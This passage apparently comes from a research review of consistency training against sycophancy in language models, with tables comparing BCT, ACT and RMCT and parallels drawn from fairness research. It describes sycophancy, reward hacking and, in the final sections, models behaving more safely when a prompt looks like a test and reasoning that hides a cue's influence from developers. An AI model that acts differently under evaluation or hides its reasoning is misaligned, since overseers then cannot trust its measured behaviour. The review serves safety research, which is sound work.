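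A tester should vary the kind of cue, which can matter as much as the question. An opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 points, while a mild challenge that named no alternative moved it by only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved more after the challenge (21.7 points) than after the opinion (13.1). Across ten models, susceptibility to opinions was almost uncorrelated with susceptibility to challenges. A tester should also vary the cue's position, since Gupta and colleagues found that the benefit of training depends on it.

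Noise is a particular concern when comparing languages. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports, for each language and type of pressure, the share of trials in which the model abandons its original answer. This measure would be higher in a language where the model is less sure of its answers, even if the pressure had no effect. A control without pressure in each language would separate the effect of pressure from noise.

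Subgroups that a tester defines after seeing the results can show gaps that are due only to chance. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. In the example at the start of this section, where the cue has no effect, 21% of prompts switch towards the cued answer by chance. Those prompts, taken as a subgroup, have a gap of 100 points, which disappears when the tester samples new responses to them.

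A tester makes the same error less obviously by keeping only prompts on which the model's single clean response avoided the suggested answer. The clean rate in that subset is zero by construction, but the rate with the cue is still 30%, so the cue appears to have a 30-point effect. The tester can safely divide prompts by clean behaviour by using one set of clean responses to form the subgroups and another to measure the gap.

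It is best to choose subgroups in advance, or to search for them in half the prompts and test them on the other half. Gupta and colleagues kept their predictions in an append-only file, reported the ones that failed, and labelled unplanned analyses as exploratory. They first noticed the effect of cue position on one model and treated a second model as the real test. Huang and Zhang repeated their comparison of opinions and challenges on 80 new dilemmas with reworded prompts, and the models again ranked differently under the two kinds of pressure.

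As Wang notes, people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, so an experimenter can't ask someone the same question repeatedly and get independent answers. But a model can give hundreds of independent answers to each version of a prompt, so the experimenter can check whether a subgroup's gap comes from a few strongly affected prompts or from a small shift on all of them.

Kearns and colleagues give small groups little weight partly because their rates are hard to estimate. That reason is weaker for prompts, because a developer can write more of them for a small subgroup, whereas an auditor of lending decisions can't create more applicants. Questions about drug doses might make up only 1% of a model's ordinary use, so a 50-percentage-point gap there would have a weighted size of 0.005. The developer can write 1,000 such questions to measure the gap precisely, then set the tolerance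 according to how much harm the gap could do.

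## Does the model learn to judge a cue or only to give it less weight?

Users' suggestions are sometimes right, so a model that ignores all of them can make more mistakes than one that follows some. Most developers would prefer *selectivity*, where the model resists cues that point to a wrong answer but still uses cues that point to a right one. A selective model treats clean and cued prompts differently, so training for equal rates or identical responses works against selectivity. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this training mostly teaches a model to give the trained cue less weight, whether the cue is right or wrong.

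### What a suggestion is worth

Suppose a question has two options and the model gives each a probability of 50%. A source that is right 70% of the time then suggests B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B becomes

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 70%.

Response invariance and per-prompt rate parity both require the model to stay at 50%. On questions like this, a model that picks the more probable option is right 70% of the time if it applies Bayes' rule and 50% if it ignores the suggestion, so invariance lowers accuracy by 20 points. A model that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities loses 8 points. With Bayes' rule it gives the suggested answer 70% of the time and is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, compared with 50% if it ignores the suggestion.

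The calculation is simpler in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Bayes' rule adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the log-odds of the suggested answer, whatever the model's prior probability. This is the weight the suggestion deserves. Invariance sets the weight to zero. A model that moves from 50% to 90% gives the suggestion a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2, as if the source were right 90% of the time.

The table compares the accuracy of these three weights when the source's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The model is undecided on half the questions, and its own answer is right 80% of the time on the other half.

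| Weight given to the suggestion | Undecided | 80% sure | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (too much) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.85 (Bayes' rule) | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| 0 (invariance) | 50% | 80% | 65% |

Training that lowers the weight from 2.2 to zero stops wrong suggestions from causing any errors, but it also lowers accuracy from 70% to 65%. A test that used only wrong suggestions would show the benefit but not the drop in accuracy.

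A model judges a cue if it weighs the cue by the evidence behind it, such as the source's record or the quality of an argument. A model can also become more resistant to cues without judging them, by giving every cue less weight.

### Right and wrong suggestions lose the same influence

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a model learns to judge a cue or only to give it less weight. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, attention matching and RMCT on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each training prompt began with a suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of the questions. They wrote down 27 predictions before running the experiments that tested them, and 14 held.

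One test took questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training. Gupta and colleagues suggested either the right answer or another wrong one, and counted how often the model gave the suggested answer:

| | Right suggestion, before → after | Wrong suggestion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, attention matching | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
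| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, attention matching | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Right suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones in every row.

A second test used 400 questions, with six wordings of the suggestion at four places in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues measured how often the model followed right suggestions on questions it otherwise got wrong, and wrong suggestions on questions it otherwise got right. They counted a method as selective only if the fall in the rate for right suggestions was at most half the fall for wrong ones. In seven of the eight cases, the fall for right suggestions was 1.10 to 1.36 times the fall for wrong ones. The exception was BCT on Llama, with a ratio of 3.55, because the rate fell by only 4 points for wrong suggestions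 and by 15 for right ones. The untrained models followed right suggestions more often than wrong ones, so the rate for right suggestions had further to fall. If the falls are measured as proportions of the starting rates, the seven ratios are between 0.84 and 1.06, still well above one half.

The training objectives explain much of this, since a model minimises each of them by ignoring the cue. Nothing in the training data rewarded trusting the suggestions either. Even when a suggestion was right, the clean answer that BCT copied often disagreed with it (for 144 of the 239 right suggestions on Gemma and 114 on Llama). And the suggestions were right only 20% of the time, less often than a random guess on a four-option question.

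One weakness of this test is that the right and wrong suggestions had the same wording and no supporting evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. By that standard, rejecting an unsupported suggestion is not a mistake, even if the suggestion is correct. A model can still use its own knowledge to judge whether a suggested answer is plausible, but the untrained models followed right suggestions only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones on the same questions. The results therefore show that training makes models give less weight to unsupported suggestions, but not how the trained models would treat good evidence.

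### The same cue in a different place

If the models had learned how far to trust a suggestion, moving it to another part of the prompt should make little difference. But it made a large one. The table shows how much of the following of wrong suggestions each method removed:

| | Before the question | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 13% | 9% |
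| Gemma, attention matching | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, attention matching | 92% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 75% | 62% |

The negative figures mean that BCT made Llama follow late suggestions more than before. Suggestions after the options were stronger to begin with, but the difference remained when Gupta and colleagues compared suggestions of similar initial strength.

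RMCT seems to depend least on the cue's position, but on Gemma this mostly reflects the trained model's tendency to answer D, which it did on 54% of clean prompts. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted every wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions whose right answer was the letter the model chose most often. By this count, RMCT on Gemma removed only 18% of cue-following when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end, less than BCT. On Llama, it still removed 63% and 51%, respectively.

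Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that look up the suggested letter and pass its influence on to the answer. The trained models still used these heads. Gupta and colleagues ran the trained models on cued prompts but replaced these heads' activations with those from the clean prompts. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that the cue still caused, while replacing the activations of random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. In the untrained models, replacing the identified heads' activations had corrected 82% of the errors on Gemma and 65% on Llama.

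ACT and attention matching seem to work mainly in the layers before these heads. When Gupta and colleagues copied the attention weights of one block of earlier layers into the untrained model, they reproduced between 49% and 73% of the improvement. Copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. On Gemma, the heads that look up the suggestion attended to it about a fifth less on questions where training had helped, and almost as much as before where it hadn't. This suggests that training weakens the signal that reaches the heads but doesn't change how the heads work.

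All these results come from two small models that answered with a letter and no reasoning, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for answers that include reasoning. Each method also kept its inventors' settings, which may explain differences between the methods. When Gupta and colleagues reran RMCT under its original conditions, it reduced switches towards the trained cue from 65% of questions to 36%, compared with about 14% in the original run. The comparison on identical questions was exploratory and not among the predictions. Gupta and colleagues do cite some evidence from larger models. Tang and Khanna trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with a target equivalent to BCT's and found that the models agreed less with users who suggested the right answer.

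### Better targets for BCT

If BCT fails to teach selectivity because its targets ignore whether the cue is right, better targets might help. Gupta and colleagues tried two. In Bayes-BCT, they drew each target from the distribution

p(a) ∝ π₀(a | x) · L(a),

where L(a) is r for the suggested option and (1 − r)/(K − 1) for each of the other K − 1 options. This is Bayes' rule for a source that is right with probability r. With four options and r = 0.8, the suggested option becomes 0.8/(0.2/3) = 12 times as likely relative to each of the others. If the model gave it a probability of 10% on the clean prompt, the target gives it 57%.

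The other variant used the correct answers to choose each training target. The target was the model's clean answer if that was right, and the suggested answer if only the suggestion was right. The variant dropped questions where both were wrong.

On Gemma, the two variants made both effects smaller without separating them:

| | Fall for right suggestions | Fall for wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
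| BCT | 38 points | 30 points |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 28 points | 19 points |
| BCT with correct answers | 24 points | 23 points |

On Llama, neither variant clearly reduced the following of wrong suggestions.

Bayes-BCT was unlikely to teach a model to judge its sources, because it uses the same r for every suggestion. Its targets therefore give every suggestion the same weight, and only the model's existing knowledge can favour right suggestions. The assumed reliability of 80% was also far from the actual 20%. To learn when to trust a source, a model would presumably need training prompts in which some visible feature, such as the source's record, predicts whether the suggestion is right.

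Putting the training cue at all four positions fixed the problem with position. BCT then made Gemma follow wrong suggestions at the end of the prompt 93% less often, and Llama 55% less often. But right suggestions still lost more influence than wrong ones.

### Resisting users and accepting evidence

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models respond to better evidence. They took questions that Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) answered correctly, and added a claim that a plausible wrong option was right. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

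Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in another that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both, so a desire for the user's approval explains little of this effect. The models therefore already give different weights to different sources, and sycophancy about facts may largely consist of giving the user's word too much weight.

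The difficulty is lowering that weight without lowering the others. Shapira and colleagues compared how often each model accepted a position from the user and from a source described as trustworthy. On half the questions, the model's first answer had been wrong and the suggested position was right.

| | Accepts the user's position | Accepts the credible source's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
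| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 does far better in the first column, but it also rejected most claims from the credible source, including corrections of its own mistakes. The source's credibility made less difference to Opus 5 than to Sonnet 5 (6 points compared with 20).

A model that is more confident in its answers would resist claims from anyone, so confidence alone could explain the difference between models. Shapira and colleagues therefore also added instructions against sycophancy to a single model's prompt. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they lowered the model's acceptance of claims from both the user and the credible source, and the two decreases had a correlation of 0.87.

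To test whether deference to users and responsiveness to external sources depend on the same weights, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two open models with billions of weights. They chose the weights using only examples of deference to users. The models then deferred less to users, even with new questions and wordings, and kept most of their general abilities. They also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, whether the source was right or wrong. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from external sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they used new examples of deference to users, so the two behaviours depend only partly on the same weights.

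Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off in training. They measured how often a model gives up a right answer under unsupported pressure, and how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a note with supporting evidence. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers in 71% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 61%, on average. They then trained four open models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely.

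Training models only to resist pressure succeeded in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 the models became worse at using evidence by at least one measure. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers 33 points less often, but it also accepted corrections about 50 points less often. Training models both to resist pressure and to use evidence helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations the two abilities did not improve together. The best result was on questions about lesser-known people and things, where Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers 47 points less often and accepted corrections 14 to 20 points more often.

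The objection to Gupta and colleagues' comparison doesn't apply to these tests, because here the model had a visible reason to change its answer. But the tests only partly measure judgement, because the notes always supported the right answer. A model that accepted any note would get a perfect score for using evidence.

### Training for both

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had more success. They had two models discuss trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn. Each reply got a point if it contained the right answer, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. They used DPO to make higher-scoring replies more likely, training on equal numbers of examples where the model should hold firm and where it should give way. For comparison, they also trained models only on examples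 of holding firm.

| | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 27% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to resist | 55% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for both | 62% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 55% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to resist | 51% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained for both | 80% | 69% |

Training the larger model only to resist did not even make it better at keeping right answers, partly because it sometimes refused to answer. With balanced training, both models improved on both measures. The 70B model's accuracy also stayed at 73% after training when a user simply doubted its answers, whereas before training it had fallen from 73% to 40%.

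Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the trained 8B model decides. They could predict with 96% accuracy whether it would switch, using only the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. So the model had learned to compare answers, which is a form of selectivity, but not to judge the source. Comparing answers helps most when the model partly knows the right one. When it has no idea, as in the 50% example above, it has to rely on the source's record.

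It is unclear why balanced training worked better here than in Ma and colleagues' experiments. The training method may matter as well as the data. Gupta and colleagues cite a test by Yang and Yeung in which preference optimisation taught a model when to accept persuasion, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same targets did not.

### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

Fairness researchers have terms for letting an attribute matter in some ways but not others. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a variable *resolving* if a protected attribute influences it in a way they accept as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley admissions case, the choice of department can be resolving. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if the attribute can influence it along a causal path without a resolving variable.

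If no variable counts as resolving, the attribute must not influence the decision at all, which is how response invariance treats a cue. A less strict rule would let a user's message influence the answer through the evidence it contains, but not through signs that the user wants a particular answer.

To follow such a rule, the model needs to know which answer the user hopes for. Suppose a message's pull towards B is 2 if the user hopes for B, plus 1 for each sound argument. From a total pull of 3, a model cannot tell whether the user gave three sound arguments or gave one and hopes for B. If it also knows that the user hopes for B, it can subtract 2 and respond only to the argument. Kilbertus and colleagues reach the same conclusion for decisions about people. In general, a predictor without access to the protected attribute cannot remove the attribute's illegitimate influence without also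 losing its legitimate influence. When part of a cue's influence is legitimate, this is an argument against methods like ACT, which try to remove information about the cue from the activations.

Kilbertus and colleagues also define a narrower rule, which forbids only influence through a chosen *proxy*, such as a person's name. It requires

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′, where R is the decision and do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p by intervention. A developer could apply this rule to a user's tone by rewriting the same arguments in a confident and a hesitant voice and requiring the same response to both.

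Tests of fairness have had the same blind spot as tests that use only wrong suggestions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rest on the idea that a fair model ignores group differences. They wrote eight new ones, in which half the questions call for different treatment. For example, an employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They score models on two measures:

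- *Difference awareness* is the share of these questions on which the model correctly treats the groups differently.
- *Contextual awareness* is the share of correct distinctions among all the cases where the model draws a distinction, leaving out those where it picks the wrong group on a question that does call for one.

Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on either new measure. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness further. One model correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after such an instruction it said that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so they made the model draw more distinctions without making it better at judging when to draw them.

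The same two measures apply to suggestions. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison on identical questions, BCT cut the share of right suggestions that Gemma followed from 62% to 6%, and the share of wrong ones from 57% to 5%. Assuming right and wrong suggestions are equally common, the share of followed suggestions that were right hardly changed, from 62/(62 + 57) = 52% to 6/(6 + 5) = 55%. RMCT raised this share from 52% to about 73%, but Gemma then followed only 11% of right suggestions.

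*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation of the fairness results. Models may recognise relevant differences between groups but default to equal treatment when they have to identify the differences and decide what follows from them at once. Asking for the two steps separately improved results across four benchmarks and ten models. A similar approach to suggestions would be to ask the model to assess the source before it answers.

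### Cues that carry no evidence

Some cues, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, seem never to carry evidence, so ignoring them should not make a model less accurate. If the right answer is equally likely to be in any position, Bayes' rule gives position a weight of zero, which is also what invariance requires. This is a good argument for invariance as a target in such cases, but it has exceptions.

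Changing the order of the options can change the meaning of a question, for instance if one option is "none of the above". The rest of the prompt can also turn an arbitrary mark into evidence. The black square that Chua and colleagues used as a cue means nothing in itself, but the worked examples give the model a good reason to expect it to mark the right answer. A model that follows the square has learned from the examples, which is usually what a developer wants.

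Training may lower a model's accuracy even when meeting the target doesn't require it. Gupta and colleagues found that no method lowered accuracy on clean prompts by more than 5 points on their main test, but BCT lowered Gemma's accuracy from 60% to 51% on a separate set of MMLU questions.

Training on one cue can also change how a model responds to others. BCT taught Llama to resist bare suggestions, but the model became more likely to accept an argument for a wrong option. It accepted such arguments on 74% of the questions it otherwise got right, up from 51% before training.

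## What if the model becomes consistent by behaving equally badly?

A model that responds "I can't help with that" to every prompt meets all four constraints, from aggregate parity to response invariance. The constraints limit how much the model's behavior can differ between clean and cued prompts, but they don't require good responses. Dwork and colleagues point out that individual fairness has the same limitation, since a classifier that gives everyone the same distribution of decisions always satisfies it. They therefore use a separate loss function, which assigns a penalty to each decision for each person, to choose among the classifiers that satisfy individual fairness.

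BCT and ACT train the model to match the original model's performance on clean prompts, good or bad, whereas RMCT's target can move during training. Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer in 20% of samples on the clean prompt and in 50% when the user suggests it. The gap closes if the cued rate falls to 20%, but also if the clean rate rises to 50%. RMCT rewards only the responses to the cued prompt, so it doesn't directly push the clean rate up. But the model uses the same weights for both prompts, so training on one can affect its responses to the other.

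### Levelling down

Fairness researchers call this problem *levelling down*. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term for equality achieved by making the better-off group, or every group, worse off. Their main example is a system that screens patients for future lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones.

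Suppose the system catches 80% of cancers in white patients and 60% in Black patients. The developers raise the rate for Black patients to 70% by flagging more borderline cases, but raising it further would cause too many false alarms. A method that requires equal rates can still close the gap by clearing borderline white patients until the rate for white patients also falls to 70%. The system then misses 10 more cancers for every 100 white patients with cancer, and no Black patient benefits.

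Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to how developers choose a model. Rates can be equal at any level from 0% to 100%, so developers pick the most accurate model with equal rates. Changing the decisions the classifier is least sure of reduces accuracy the least. Both groups contain such cases, so the method raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. When they ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, the gaps closed because the lower rates rose and the higher rates fell. They also cite an analysis of computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap but caught fewer true cases in every group on average.

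Fairness reports often give only the difference between groups, which doesn't show which group gained or lost. The aggregate gap between prompts with and without a cue has the same weakness. Suppose a model is right on 80% of prompts without a cue and 60% of prompts with a cue that suggests a wrong answer. Training could close the gap by raising the second rate to 80% or by lowering the first to 60%. A tester has to report both rates to show which happened.

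Levelling down also occurs outside the laboratory. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to make ad audiences more balanced. The system improved the balance as the settlement measures it, but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. Meta can satisfy the settlement's measures even if total views fall.

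Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down harms one group for nobody's benefit and wastes a chance to help the group that was worse off. In philosophy, the levelling-down objection targets *strict egalitarianism*, which values equality regardless of how well off people are. A strict egalitarian would have to see some good in Jackson, Mississippi, closing its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them, a decision the US Supreme Court upheld in 1971.

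They do allow exceptions where the loss serves a further goal. A college that spends heavily on men's sport may have to cut that budget to fund women's sport fairly, because money is limited. But accuracy isn't limited in this way. Missing more cancers in one group doesn't help doctors find more in another, and giving worse answers to clean prompts doesn't improve the answers to cued ones.

### Training models that already have faults

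Consistency training can also strengthen a fault that the model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 open models that they had deliberately trained to have one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking* is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that works only on the known test cases.
- *Emergent misalignment* is harmful behaviour in general that arises from training on one narrow kind, such as risky financial advice.
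- A *spurious correlation* is a coincidence in the training data that the model relies on. Here, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have certain ratings.
- *Sycophancy* here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

They applied seven methods, including BCT and ACT. The other five train the model on its own responses after a step meant to make these more consistent, such as keeping the response the model is most confident in, keeping answers that agree across formats, or asking the model to improve its own draft. These five don't compare prompts with and without a cue.

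| Fault | Share of runs in which it decreased | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

BCT and ACT were designed to reduce sycophancy, and in earlier experiments they did. Africa and Mani attribute the different result to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary models, whose clean responses were mostly not sycophantic, whereas these models were often sycophantic on clean prompts too, so training copied the fault. This explanation seems incomplete, because the clean prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no wrong answer to confirm. The rise under BCT could also be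 due to chance, since sycophancy fell in 35% of its 20 runs.

The effect of consistency training also depended on whether the starting model was instruction-tuned. Across the methods that generate their own training responses, it raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning but left it almost unchanged (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned versions. Most users talk to instruction-tuned models, so the finding matters most to developers who apply consistency training before instruction tuning.

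### Selection or a shift in the training text?

Africa and Mani prove a condition for when selection makes a fault worse. Suppose a method samples k responses to a prompt, gives each a score S, and trains on the one with the highest score. Let

η(s) = P(response shows the fault | S = s).

If η rises with the score, the selected response shows the fault at least as often as a random one, and increasing k never lowers the rate. If η falls with the score, selection makes the fault less frequent.

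For example, suppose half of a model's responses are confident and half are hesitant, and 60% of the confident ones and 20% of the hesitant ones are sycophantic. Overall, 40% of the responses are sycophantic. If the method samples two responses and keeps the more confident one, it keeps a confident response 75% of the time, so the sycophancy rate rises to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. With three samples, it rises to 55%.

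In the experiments, however, η was nearly flat for most combinations of method and fault. The share of faulty responses usually varied by less than 10 points between low and high scores, too little to explain the large changes after training. Selection was also not necessary. When the methods sampled only a single response on a Llama model trained to hack rewards, one reduced the fault by 22 points and another by 17.

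Africa and Mani therefore put most of the effect down to *distribution shift*, meaning that the training responses differ from what the model would normally write, even if nobody has picked among them. They define its size as the average over prompts of

KL(Q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x)),

where Q is the distribution of training responses and P is the faulty model's own. A request to improve a draft, for instance, changes the style and content of the response before any selection takes place. The source of the responses also mattered. Replacing some of them with responses from the original instruction-tuned 8B model reduced reward hacking further, but replacing them with responses from a stronger 70B model worked less well.

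Distribution shift is a more convincing explanation for the faults that decreased than for sycophancy. As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on a single response per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable token. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points on average but left sycophancy about the same (−0.7 points). Keeping the most confident response raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and asking the model to improve its draft raised it by 7.8. They attribute the increase in sycophancy to selection and scoring. But the method with the larger increase revises one draft without choosing between candidates, so selection can't be the whole explanation either. They acknowledge that a complete causal account is still missing.

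They also suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across samples and prompts and weakens behaviour that varies. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while attempts at reward hacking took many forms. When two models of different sizes wrote training responses to the same prompts, their distributions differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. If they are right, faults that a model shows reliably are the most likely to survive consistency training.

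After consistency training, the models' average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests also rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for safety again afterwards.

### Balanced answers that don't help

Some prompts ought to receive comparable treatment but not the same response. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies requests about matching political subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. A critique of socialism can't have the same text as a critique of capitalism, so the two can match only in properties such as tone, number of caveats and effort. In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity at length but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique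 instead.

They score models on two measures. For *sentiment consistency*, a judge model reads both responses and looks for differences in framing. For *helpfulness consistency*, the judge scores each response separately on how directly and fully it helps. Despite its name, the second measure is an average of these scores, so a model can't do well on it by being equally unhelpful to both sides.

Balance and helpfulness are each easy to achieve alone. A model trained only for balance tends to hedge, refuse or present both sides of everything, while one trained only for helpfulness adopts whatever slant the prompt requests and leaves the differences in framing in place. Phan and colleagues also tried Anthropic's published instruction for its models to be even-handed, which improved sentiment consistency but reduced helpfulness by about as much.

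Their training method, Political Consistency Training, combines the two aims. Some training prompts earn a reward for helpfulness alone. On the others, the reward is

r = r_bias(b) · r_help(h),

where b is a score for political slant from 1 (left) to 5 (right) and h is a score for helpfulness. The first factor is largest at b = 3, midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample response on the same topic. The second is zero for broken output, small for fence-sitting and large for real help.

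Because the factors are multiplied, a balanced refusal earns nothing. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1 and the refusal has factors of 1 and 0. Adding them would give the refusal 1, the same as a response with 0.5 on each. Multiplying them gives the refusal 0 and the other response 0.25.

With about 500 training prompts of each kind, the scores of Qwen3-14B, an open model, changed as follows:

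| | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best other model | 47.4% | 87.6% |

Training and testing used different models as judges, so the gains don't just reflect one judge's preferences. On a separate set of paired political requests, the model treated 98% of pairs comparably, up from 82%. The method still depends on its sample responses. If the left-leaning sample is milder than the right-leaning one, the midpoint between them is off centre, and the model learns that slant as if it were balanced.

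A model can also avoid agreeing with a user's mistake without correcting it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports this in a different kind of training. Inoculation prompting fine-tunes a model on prompts that openly ask for an unwanted behaviour, in the hope that the model won't show it when nobody asks. With the better placement of the request, the models confirmed users' wrong answers 20.9 points less often on average, but they gave a real correction in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition. Instead they refused, gave no usable answer, kept the user's answer while seeming to disagree, or didn't commit to an answer. The paper calls this *behavioural substitution*.

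Rate matching alone would not prevent substitution. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer in 5% of samples on the clean prompt and 60% when the user suggests it. If training turns 55 of those 60 points into refusals, the rates match and the reward is zero, even though the user gets no answer in the refused samples. A tester therefore has to count correct answers, other wrong answers and refusals separately.

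### When the cue is a sign of a test

For a user's suggestion, the clean prompt is the natural reference. For signs that a prompt is a test, the developer has to decide which side the model should imitate. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests when they look like a test and 10% when they look like ordinary use. With rate matching, the possible targets are:

| Reference | Target | Intended result |
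|---|---|---|
| Test-like prompts | 2% | Ordinary use becomes as safe as the tests |
| Ordinary prompts | 10% | Tests show what happens in ordinary use |
| Both, taking the mean | 6% | Both rates change |
| Both, taking the minimum | 2% | The higher rate falls |

Using ordinary prompts as the reference trains the model to behave as badly in tests as it does elsewhere. If it complies with harmful requests 2% of the time in tests and 10% of the time on ordinary prompts, a compliant response in a test would earn −(0.02 − 0.10)(1 − 0.02), or about +0.08, so training would reward it. This is deliberate levelling down, but it fits the exception Mittelstadt and colleagues allow, because it serves a further goal. A developer who sees the true rate of 10% can then use other training to reduce it.

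The harmful behaviour may spread. Narrow training on harmful responses produced the broader emergent misalignment in Africa and Mani's models, so rewarding compliance in tests might also make the model comply more often in ordinary use. Training a separate copy and using it only for measurement would be safer. If the copy behaves worse than the original on a test, the original may have been reacting to signs of the test, although training could also have changed the copy in other ways.

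Using test-like prompts as the reference aims directly at safer behaviour. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* proposes training a model to behave well in openly hypothetical scenarios, then using consistency training to extend that behaviour to realistic ones. This requires training prompts that the model takes to be real. In a comment on the proposal, Jannes Elstner, who later co-wrote the paper on rate matching, objects that the model may come to treat every training prompt as a test. It would then comply with 2% of harmful requests on both kinds of prompt, so the gap would be zero and training would have nothing to correct. In real use, where the signs are different, the rate could still be 10%. The same objection applies when ordinary prompts are the reference, since they also have to seem ordinary to the model.

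Elstner also objects that BCT might teach a model to keep what it knows about its situation out of its reasoning in general. If a prompt contains "you're in an evaluation" and the target response comes from a prompt without those words, the model has to reason and answer as if it hadn't read them. Unlike a user's guess, which is irrelevant to how the model should work out an answer, a sign of a test is true information about the model's situation. Elstner concedes that the distinction may not be clean, because in both cases the developer has decided that the feature shouldn't affect behaviour.

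Imran and colleagues likewise warn that hiding a cue's influence would be especially harmful when the cue is a sign of a test, because developers read a model's reasoning for signs that it is behaving differently in tests. Elstner suggests rewarding only the final action, as RMCT does, though Imran and colleagues left applying RMCT to signs of a test for future work.

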